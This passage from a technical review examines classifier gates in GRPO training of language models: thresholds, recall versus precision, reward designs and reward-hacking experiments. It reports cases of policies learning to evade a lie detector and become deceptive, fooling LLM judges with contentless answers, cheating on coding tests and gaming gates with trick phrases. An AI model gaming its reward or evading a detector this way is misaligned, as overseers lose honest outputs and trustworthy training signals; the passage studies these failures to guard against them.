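| Precision when 5% of outputs are acceptable | 33.3% | 67.8% |

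The loose gate has the higher J and the strict gate has the higher precision, however common acceptable outputs are. Passing a gate multiplies the odds that an output is acceptable by the ratio of recall to the false acceptance rate, which is 9.5 for the loose gate and 40 for the strict one.

The mix does affect how many more good and bad outputs the loose gate accepts than the strict gate. If 30% of outputs are acceptable, the loose gate accepts 45 more good outputs per 1,000 and 56 more bad ones. If only 5% are acceptable, it accepts 7 to 8 more good outputs and 76 more bad ones, or about ten extra bad outputs for each extra good one.

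Maximising J favours that trade. At 5% acceptable, there are 19 bad outputs for each good one, so J gives losing one good output the same weight as accepting 19 bad ones. Few designers would choose that weighting. Maximising precision has the opposite flaw. A gate that accepted 1% of good outputs and 0.01% of bad ones would have a precision of 84% on the same mix, but it would reject 99% of the good outputs.

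Researchers disagree about which to prioritise during training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue for J because, in their mathematical model of GRPO, it determines whether the policy improves and largely how fast. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the test results. As they had predicted, the policy improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

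But their results also suggest that J doesn't fully predict the policy's score. Gupta and Joshi compare two of the runs, both with a J of 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with no errors. The difference is small, but false acceptances did more harm than J alone would predict.

Plesner and colleagues recommend moderate accuracy with high precision, and their small verifier, which had high recall but low precision, did train a much worse policy than the large one. However, they acknowledge that their data do not establish a general preference for precision over recall. Their experiment with unequal error rates could not have done so, because of how they added the noise. They made one random decision about false rejections and another about false acceptances for each whole group of outputs. With a as the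 false rejection rate and b as the false acceptance rate, the effect on a group's GRPO signal was:

- unchanged with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)
- reversed with probability ab
- erased with probability a + b − 2ab

Swapping a and b changes none of these figures. With a at 20% and b at 2%, the strict gate preserves the signal 78.4% of the time, reverses it 0.4% of the time and removes it otherwise. A very loose gate with 98% recall and a 20% false acceptance rate would give the same figures. The two gates are therefore identical in the experiment, although a designer would find them very different.

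Gupta and Joshi list the question as unresolved and cite a result that complicates both positions. A verifier with only 25% to 39% precision improved training when researchers used it to weight votes between answers, but worsened it when they used it as a hard filter. Low precision may therefore harm a gate more than a score.

For random errors, the evidence favours J, with some extra weight on false acceptances. A strict gate is easier to justify when errors are exploitable, meaning that the policy can learn to produce the feature that causes a false acceptance. A 2% false acceptance rate could come from unrelated mistakes and stay at 2%, or from one trick that the policy later uses in every output. J and precision are the same in both cases. A designer who suspects exploitable errors should first set a maximum false acceptance rate, then choose the threshold with the highest recall within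 that limit. If that recall is too low to train on, changing the threshold won't help, and the classifier itself has to be improved.

### Scores with too few values

A threshold can only separate outputs that have different scores. Suppose 2% of acceptable outputs score 0.7, 40% score 0.9 and the other 58% score 1.0. The possible recalls are 100%, 98% and 58%, so a designer who wants 95% has to use a threshold that gives 98% and also accepts any failures that score 0.9. If the program accepts only scores above 0.9, instead of scores of at least 0.9, recall drops from 98% to 58%.

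Language models often use only a few distinct values when asked for a numeric score. Alves and Vermeersch had Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, and 81% of its answers were correct. They compared several ways of deciding which answers were safe to use without human review. The model used only 8 distinct values when it rated its own confidence as it answered, and 13 when it judged the answer in a separate call.

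A linear probe trained on the same model's internal activations gave a continuous range of scores. The probe accepted 62.1% of all answers at a threshold where 95% of accepted answers were correct. The separate judging call accepted 0.5% at the same precision, and no threshold on the model's own confidence ratings reached 95%. The judge was a 2-billion-parameter model assessing itself, and a larger one might have done better.

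A score can be well calibrated and still have this problem. Calibration means that, for example, about 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct. The average gap between score and accuracy was 0.07 for the model's own ratings and 0.22 for the probe. The ratings looked better because they stayed close to the overall average, which makes them little help in judging any particular answer. The probe's scores were too low but ranked the answers usefully, and a simple rescaling cut its gap to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

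A designer can often get finer scores from the same judge. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had three open models rate responses from 1 to 5, and 5 was the most probable rating for 55% to 77% of responses. Using only the most probable rating would have tied most responses at 5. They instead averaged the five ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each. For commercial models whose probabilities weren't available, they averaged ten sampled ratings, but 27% to 36% of pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied. Before setting a threshold, a designer should count the distinct scores and check how many outputs share the score nearest the target.

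### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold is specific to the classifier and the outputs used to set it. Retraining the classifier can shift all its scores even if it still ranks outputs in the same order, so every new version needs a new threshold.

A threshold can lose recall on new outputs even when the classifier stays the same. Kang and colleagues set thresholds for 95% recall on one dataset, then applied them to a related one. Recall fell to 54% on photographs with added fog, and to 89% on video from the same street on a different day. The original thresholds used all the available labels, so a small sample can't explain these drops. Choosing new thresholds with a limited number of labels from the new data raised average recall to 100% and 96%, respectively. Kang (2025) points out in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* that a model's failures can be correlated with conditions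 such as bad weather, so they may all occur together.

Alves and Vermeersch found that their probe's ranking carried over to new questions better than its threshold did. They tested the probe on six question sets it had not been trained on, keeping the threshold at 0.5. The chance that it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one fell only from 88% to 83%, but recall on correct answers fell from 76% to 63%, and precision from 95% to 88%. These figures imply a false acceptance rate of about one in six on both the old and new questions. Precision fell largely because the model answered only 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% of the old ones.

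Resetting the threshold on the new questions restored 95% precision, but the probe then accepted only 20.7% of answers, a third of the original share. A designer can correct a misplaced threshold with new labels, but the classifier may still be less useful than before.

The same problem can arise between prompts in a single dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 reward models they tested scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. One threshold for all prompts would therefore reject more responses to long prompts without good reason.

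Separate thresholds for different kinds of prompt can correct this, but each needs its own examples. With five kinds, the minimum rises from 59 acceptable outputs to 295, which gives 95% confidence in each threshold separately. Being 95% confident that all five meet the target requires about 99% confidence in each, which takes at least 90 acceptable outputs per kind, or 450 in total. When the gate is used in training, the policy's outputs keep changing, so even a well-chosen threshold eventually goes out of date.

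### When recall means catching violations

The procedure so far aims for high recall on acceptable outputs. Designers of lie detectors and content filters usually use "recall" to mean recall on violations. In that setting, the threshold can determine whether training makes a policy honest or deceptive. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

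They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. They counted a response as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicted it. Their detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 5% of the examples to train it and held out a tenth of those, about 300, to set the threshold.

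Three hundred examples were too few for the strictest limits on false alarms. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would average 0.3 false alarms in 300 truthful responses, so a designer would usually see none and couldn't tell 0.1% from 0.01%. Cundy and Gleave could not set the detector's recall below about 50% to 60%, which would have taken thousands of examples. They therefore reported the recall they measured on the much larger main dataset, where the detector caught about 68% of deceptive responses at a 0.1% false alarm rate and about 91% at 1%. When it caught more than 99%, the false alarm rate was over 10%.

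The detector affected training only through the labels. Cundy and Gleave simulated cheap labellers who preferred deceptive responses to truthful ones unless the detector flagged the deception. The labellers valued an undetected deceptive response at 2, a truthful one at 1 and a detected deceptive one at −1. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and used GRPO to train the policy against it. For comparison, they also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the labelled pairs without having the policy generate new responses. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each policy was deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

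The table gives results for three of the policies:

| Training method | Detector's recall on deceptive responses | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model was deceptive 22% of the time, so GRPO training with the weaker detector made it far more deceptive. Under GRPO, deception stayed low with detectors that caught more than 90% of deceptive responses, but jumped to over 85% once recall fell below about 70%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as recall fell and stayed under 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO does worse because the policy tries many responses and gets direct feedback on which ones escape detection.

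A simple calculation would not have predicted the 93%. If the policy's deceptive responses were no harder to detect than those in the dataset, they would earn an average reward of 2 − 3t, where t is the detector's recall. Truthful responses earn 1, so honesty should earn more whenever t is above one-third. At 57% recall, a deceptive response would earn only 0.29 on average. The policy became deceptive anyway because it learned to produce the deceptive responses that the detector missed, so the detector's measured recall no longer applied to them.

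The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector had mediocre recall. At about 68% recall, GRPO policies gave undetected deceptive responses about 90% of the time when the KL coefficient β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. At about 91% recall, β made much less difference. With DPO and a detector of about 90% recall, deception stayed below 10% at every β tested. The penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest, so it would not have the same effect with a deceptive one.

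Used as a gate for truthful responses, the detector with 68% recall accepts 99.9% of truthful responses and 32% of deceptive ones, for a J of 0.68. The detector with 91% recall accepts 99% and 9%, for a J of 0.90. Both easily meet a 95% target for accepting truthful responses, but training against the first with a weak penalty produced policies that were deceptive most of the time. A designer with a 95% target should therefore set the threshold to reject the full 5% of truthful responses that the target allows, which would have caught more than 91% of the deceptive ones.

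The recall at which policies jump to deception varies with the reward model. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model trained on the exact reward values, the detector needed a recall of about 75% to keep the policy mostly honest, up from about 60% with the ordinary reward model. A more capable reward model can use fewer examples to learn which cases the detector misses, so larger systems might need better detectors. But tests on policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

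Higher recall on violations was not always better. In the main experiments, an expensive and reliable labeller reviewed every response that the detector flagged, so false alarms cost money but did not affect the labels. In a preliminary version without this review, the training labels penalised every flagged response, truthful or not. Results were similar for detectors with 50% to 90% recall, but deception rose again above 90%. Cundy and Gleave suspect that the additional false alarms gave the reward model more information about how the detector worked. A gate used without review is closer to the preliminary version.

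Even the deceptive policies remained partly detectable. With the 57% detector, nearly all the GRPO policy's responses scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms.

These results all come from one dataset, with simulated labellers who actively preferred successful deception. An ordinary pass/fail reward gives the same value to good outputs and to failures that it passes, so the incentive to deceive should be weaker. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90% on the kinds of response the detector will face, along with DPO or a similar method, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor not used in training. Confirming 90% recall with 95% confidence takes at least 29 deceptive responses if the detector catches them all, or 300 if it misses no more than 21.

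## Putting the gate into training: filter, reward or multiplier

The same classifier and threshold can affect a policy very differently depending on how training uses the pass/fail verdict. A developer can filter training data by the verdict, use it as the whole reward, multiply a quality score by it, or subtract a penalty from the score when an output fails. This choice determines how strongly training pushes the policy to exploit the gate's errors, and whether it favours better outputs among those that pass.

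### Filtering the data

To use a gate as a filter, the developer discards the outputs it rejects and fine-tunes the policy to imitate the rest. The policy gets no verdicts on its own attempts, so it can't search for whatever passes, but it can still learn to copy failures that the filter missed. With the gate from the earlier table, a policy that imitated the accepted outputs perfectly would fail 19.7% of the time. If the developer repeats the cycle on the new policy's outputs, the process becomes more like reinforcement learning and puts more optimization pressure on the gate.

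The gate doesn't favor better outputs among those that meet its criteria, so any further quality has to come from the data. A developer can also rank the outputs that pass and keep only the best.

LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, is an early example of a threshold followed by a ranking (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Crowdworkers labelled responses from 8,000 conversations against a list of safety objectives. A response counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of three workers found no violation. The researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels, along with whether a response was sensible, specific and interesting. Because the same model wrote and judged the responses, each judgement required processing only a few extra tokens.

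To answer a user, LaMDA generated several candidates and removed those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then returned the candidate with the highest value of:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A response therefore couldn't make up for being unsafe by being witty. The ranking mattered too, because a dull response can easily be safe. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and still scored 70% on sensibleness.

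LaMDA was also fine-tuned on 800,000 turns of dialogue, selected from 2.5 million using the learned safety and quality predictions. Safety and quality improved substantially, though safety stayed below the level of human-written responses. The gains came from filtering, ranking and fine-tuning together, so they don't show how much the safety threshold contributed.

### Three rewards from one verdict

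In reinforcement learning, the policy does get verdicts on its own attempts. Let g be 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, and let s be its quality score. The developer can use g alone as the reward, multiply s by g, or subtract a penalty λ from s when the gate rejects the output. The table applies these rewards to four medical summaries, with λ at 0.5:

| Summary | Gate | Quality score s | g | g × s | s − λ(1 − g) |
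|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete and correct | Accepts | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vague | Accepts | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fluent, with a reversed finding | Rejects | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Clumsy, with a reversed finding | Rejects | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

When acceptance is the whole reward, training pushes the policy only to pass the gate more often. The complete and vague summaries earn the same reward, so any preference for the complete one has to come from the model's earlier training. A KL penalty can help preserve that preference.

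Multiplying by the score favours the complete summary and still gives zero reward for a reversed finding. If the gate wrongly passed them, the fluent summary with the reversed finding would earn 0.9 and the clumsy one only 0.2, so the policy now gains most from gate errors on outputs that the quality model scores highly. If the quality model also makes errors, an output that exploits both models can earn the highest reward of all.

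A penalty subtracts λ from the score of every output that fails the gate. With λ = 0.5, the fluent summary with the reversed finding still outscores the vague one. λ has to exceed the full range of the quality score to guarantee that no rejected output outscores an accepted one. A smaller λ makes sense only if good writing can make up for the violation.

The multiplier also requires a score with a meaningful zero, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't provide. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score in the table, the complete summary gets −0.2 and the rejected ones get 0, so training would favor the rejected summaries. The penalty doesn't have this problem, because GRPO cancels any constant added to every reward in a group. A developer who wants a multiplier should first convert the score to a positive range, such as 0 to 1.

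The rewards also behave differently when the gate accepts or rejects every output in a group. If it rejects them all, acceptance alone and the multiplier give no signal. The penalty still ranks the outputs by quality, so it would train the policy towards the most fluent reversed finding. If the gate accepts them all, the multiplier and the penalty both still train the policy to raise its quality score. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. In a group of eight where seven outputs score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the best one gets +2.65, the same as a single accepted output would get among seven rejected ones. Once a policy reliably passes the gate, GRPO therefore trains it just as strongly on small differences in quality score, including those caused by the quality model's errors.

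### When a gate stops teaching

If acceptance is the whole reward and the gate accepts each output independently with probability a, the chance that a group of n gives no signal is aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ:

| Acceptance rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

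These figures are lower limits, because prompts vary in difficulty. For example, a policy that always passes on 95% of prompts and never passes on the rest has a 95% acceptance rate, but none of its groups gives any signal.

Near saturation, much of the remaining signal may also be wrong. If a gate has 95% recall and every output is acceptable, the gate accepts 95% of them and all its rejections are false. In a group with seven accepted outputs and one rejected, the rejected output gets an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO pushes the policy away from an acceptable answer. The developer should stop training on the gate once the acceptance rate reaches about 95%. A rate well above that means the gate's recall or false acceptance rate has changed since validation, so the developer should collect new labels.

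Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose outputs all have the same reward. If the developer replaces them with new groups, getting one useful group of eight outputs means sampling about three groups at 95% acceptance, seven at 2% and 13 at 99%. Choosing prompts that the policy passes about half the time usually takes less compute. Rad and colleagues calculate that GRPO also learns fastest at that pass rate. For a perfect gate and large groups, its learning speed is proportional to [a(1 − a)]^1.5, where a is the acceptance rate, so at 95% acceptance the speed is 8% of the maximum.

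If the policy passes the gate on nearly all the available prompts, it needs another training signal, such as a quality score or a second gate. Raising the threshold also brings back rejections, but they may depend on the classifier's quirks, so the developer should check them against true labels before training on them.

When almost nothing passes, the developer should first check whether the gate is rejecting good outputs, as the rule-based mathematics checker did before TinyV corrected it. If the rejections are right, the policy needs help producing its first successes. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends fine-tuning on examples first, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. Partial credit can bring back the weaknesses of graded rewards, so limiting when it applies is safer. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that uses a process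 reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, only when every output in a group fails. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

A fallback scorer should score every attempt in a group. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that a model scored its own attempts higher than the external scorer did. They kept the two kinds of score separate because GRPO compares attempts within a group, and mixing the scores would have distorted those comparisons.

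Hints can also help a policy pass. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) collected 151 mathematics problems, each with three linked questions. During training, the policy answered the third question with solutions to the first two in its prompt. It got no hints at test time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 34.8% of the test problems after training with hints from a stronger model, compared with 19.6% after ordinary GRPO. The hinted version also used a richer reward, so the hints may not explain the whole gain.

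None of these methods will work through sampling alone if the policy has no chance of passing the gate. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a policy that never produces a correct answer doesn't change, because GRPO has no correct answers to reinforce.

### Evidence for multiplying a score by a gate

Several recent systems multiply a score by a gate, but most of those gates are rules or checks against a reference answer. Tu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their policy had to prove a stated claim, and a language model judged each proof against a human-written solution, so this gate is a reference check rather than a trained classifier. The judge also rated the quality of the reasoning, p, from 1 to 5. An incorrect proof earned nothing, and a correct one earned 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), which is at least 0.7.

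They compared this hard gate with a softer one, which let incorrect proofs earn something, and with a plain weighted sum:

| Reward | Accuracy | Incorrect proofs with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The accuracies correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46 test problems, so the hard gate leads by only two or three problems. That is weak evidence for the exact ranking, but the mechanism is convincing. Without a gate, a policy can copy the claim it has to prove, surround it with plausible steps and still earn credit. If the weighted sum keeps the same weights, an incorrect proof can earn at most 0.4, which is less than any correct proof earns. But GRPO scores each proof only relative to the others in its group, so when all of them are wrong, it still strongly reinforces the one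 that looks best.

Tan and colleagues use a rule as their gate. Their agents edit files and write reports, and a simulated user scores the work from 0 to 1 against a rubric. Before scoring, a program checks that the agent has produced the required files in valid formats. If any are missing or invalid, the reward is zero. This stops an agent from earning credit with a persuasive account of work it never delivered. A valid file with useless contents still passes the check, so the simulated user has to mark it down when scoring.

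Verma also describes a rule-based gate in a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few GPUs. A search agent learned to hack a reward with several components, so Verma made the reward depend on a correct answer. Verma advises considering such a gate when the reward rises but evaluation scores fall. Because the account covers a single project, it is useful mainly as a warning about adding rewards together.

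Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of a learned gate in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. In the first stage, they trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model in any way it could. Alongside it, they trained a small network, the Auditor, to use the reward model's internal activations to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine responses. The Hacker also got more reward when the Auditor missed its exploits, so both improved together.

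They then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on:

reward = s × A^γ

Here A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine, and γ sets how strongly low estimates reduce the score. This is a soft multiplier with no threshold. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, responses with those estimates would keep 79% and 4% of their scores.

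For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | Auditor as multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

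The multiplier did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits, so the benefit came from more than extra data. It also didn't reduce the number of coding problems the policy solved. But the policy still cheated almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning, even though the Auditor's error rates on code were 5% to 6%, which implies a J of about 0.89. Those rates were measured on a fixed set of responses, so they may not have held during training.

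The soft multiplier also needed tuning. The best γ was 2 for sycophancy and 3 for coding, and higher values suppressed too many genuine responses. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length did little better than chance at detecting cheating on code, so each kind of exploit may need its own contract and training data.

### What random errors cost

If a gate's errors are random, so that an output's chance of passing depends only on whether it is acceptable, then the average reward is the gate's recall for acceptable outputs and its false acceptance rate for unacceptable ones. The difference between the two is Youden's J. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes what the two classes have in common and leaves J as the only part of the reward that favours acceptable outputs.

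GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues show that in a large group, the average advantage of acceptable outputs over unacceptable ones is:

J / √(a(1 − a)), where a is the acceptance rate

If 30% of outputs are acceptable, a perfect gate gives a difference of 2.18. The gate with 95% recall and a 10% false acceptance rate gives 1.78, or 81% as much.

In the theory, a policy improves when J is positive, drifts without direction when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative. The model in the Python experiment solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 18.6% with J at 0.7, 13.4% with J at 0 and 0.2% with J at −0.1.

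The theory also predicts that random errors slow learning without changing the final result, so training with a gate whose J is 0.5 should take about twice as many steps as training with a perfect gate. The experiments don't settle this, because accuracy was still lower with noisier rewards when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether the runs would have converged.

The formula also helps explain why, at a J of 0.3, the policy did better with false rejections than with false acceptances. If 12.8% of outputs are correct, a strict gate that makes only false rejections accepts about 4% of outputs, while a lenient gate that makes only false acceptances accepts 74%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smaller at 4%, so it magnifies the strict gate's signal more. In groups of eight, the average advantage of correct outputs is about 0.75 with the strict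 gate and 0.60 with the lenient one.

With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final result. Training to the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an acceptable output by exp(J/b), where b is the KL coefficient. If 30% of outputs are acceptable at the start and b is 0.2, a perfect gate raises that to 98.5%, while a gate with a J of 0.5 raises it only to 84%. More training wouldn't close the gap, because at 84% the penalty already balances the weaker reward.

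J doesn't fully predict how training will go, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped 30% of the rewards. That left J at 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. They also cite an experiment where random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result shows that a policy can improve for reasons unrelated to the gate.

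How errors fall within a group matters too. In their programming task, Plesner and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the test results, in four patterns. The scores are the best that each of two models reached on the true tests, averaged over runs:

| Results that reverse together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
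| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

All four patterns had the same error rate, but errors that differed between programs in a group lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, while shared errors lowered it by at most 1.4. Most patterns had only one or two runs per model, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

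Groups in which every program is correct may explain part of the difference. If all the results in such a group reverse together, the programs still have equal rewards and GRPO learns nothing from them. If each program's results reverse independently, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one program with the wrong reward, and GRPO then trains on a difference in quality that doesn't exist. A gate that makes scattered errors on easy prompts could cause this throughout training.

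Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of errors shared by a whole group. With 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training was within 1 point of the score without errors. The 95% interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a meaningful drop is still possible. At 30%, the average drop was about 2 points. At 40%, the best score was 8.3 points lower, with an interval from 3.0 to 13.7. These intervals reflect only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

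At 50%, the test results carried no information, yet the best score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. A penalty for answers without a properly marked code block had stayed accurate, so the policy could still learn the format.

All these predictions assume that the policy can't learn to exploit the gate's errors. Rad and colleagues drew a new random error for each output, and Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so no feature of an output could reliably earn a wrong reward. A learned gate with fixed weights makes the same error every time it is given the same output. If it accepts any output that contains a certain phrase, and the policy learns to always include that phrase, recall and the false acceptance rate both rise to 100%, and J falls to 0.

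## Experiments in which policies passed the gate without the intended behaviour

A gate can accept a bad output because the classifier wrongly judges that it has the required property, or because the output has the property but still isn't what the designer wanted. If the gate for medical summaries accepts "The drug cut both strokes and serious bleeding", the classifier has made an error. If it accepts "A trial examined the effects of a drug", the classifier is right, because the summary contradicts nothing, but the requirement is too narrow.

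Improving the classifier fixes only the failures caused by its own errors. To find out whether the classifier or the written contract caused the accepted failures, the designer can ask people to check them against the contract. If most of the failures satisfy it, more training data for the classifier won't help, and the designer has to change the contract or add a second check.

Gupta and Joshi call the two causes verifier error and specification error, and describe an experiment on medical answers that had both. A judge gave the policy credit for each criterion it met on a list. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share did not rise. But judges who worked without the list still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the list was rewarding the wrong things.

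In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the contract was too narrow, whereas Cundy and Gleave's policies learned to exploit a lie detector's classification errors. The policy receives the same reward whichever the cause, so training responds in the same way, and the condition that Moya and colleagues derived for when failures grow applies to both.

### Judges that accepted answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an error in their judge when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and answered yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock phrases that normally introduce a solution, but the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs became the same phrase.

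Zhao and colleagues then gave ten contentless responses, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, to a range of judges on five sets of reasoning questions. The table compares the results for six general-purpose models with their accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers with human labels:

| Judge | Contentless responses accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
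|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were equally accurate at judging ordinary answers, but one accepted responses with no content more than four times as often as the other. The benchmark could not show this difference. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

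The obvious remedies were unreliable. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero, possibly because the judge had been checking whether the reference answered the question instead of whether the response matched the reference. On a set of open-ended questions, hiding the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many of the answers in that set are impossible to judge without the question.

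### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that improving a verifier's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a two-part reward like TinyV's, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked answers that a rule-based program had rejected. They also fine-tuned a copy of this model on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised its recall on correct answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

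The fine-tuned verifier did well for about 450 training steps. Then the reward it gave rose sharply while the reward GPT-4o would have given fell steeply, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one logged case, the verifier filled in the missing answer from the reference in its written reasoning, then judged the two equal.

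The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached a best average score of 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% using the verifier without fine-tuning and 55.0% using the rule-based program alone. The fine-tuned verifier also did poorly on general science questions. The policy's score on a graduate-level test fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9%, whereas training with the rule-based program alone raised it to 41.4%.

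Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly, with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. The small model accepted 12.3% of the fake answers before fine-tuning and 18.8% afterwards. xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier that judges answers without written reasoning, accepted only 0.4%. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy was still improving on competition problems at the last recorded step.

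This is encouraging for plain classifiers, but xVerify-3B is twice the size of the fine-tuned verifier and was trained on different data, so its output format may not be the only reason it resisted the fake answers. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since a version of xVerify with half a billion parameters resisted them equally well.

The two studies measured very different false acceptance rates for the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted lone symbols 0.4% of the time in the tests by Huang and colleagues, and 35% to 91% of the time in those by Zhao and colleagues, depending on the symbol and the questions. The studies used different prompts and problems, and the exact reason for the gap is unclear. A false acceptance rate describes a judge together with its prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt should measure it again.

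### Delay, plateau and collapse

These experiments show that policies exploit some errors, but not which errors are dangerous. To study that, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a perfect checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for 500 steps with 256 outputs per step in groups of four. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could track true success and the gate's errors at every step.

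Some of the errors were random. Others were systematic, meaning that they depended on a feature of the output, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. The table gives the share of new problems that each policy solved after training:

| Error added to the perfect checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
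| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Policy before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors and false rejections mostly slowed learning. The policy still ended up close to the one trained with the perfect checker, although OLMo3-7B had not caught up when half of its correct answers received no reward. Even a gate that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen3-1.7B learned to pass it by answering in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B by adding repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector.

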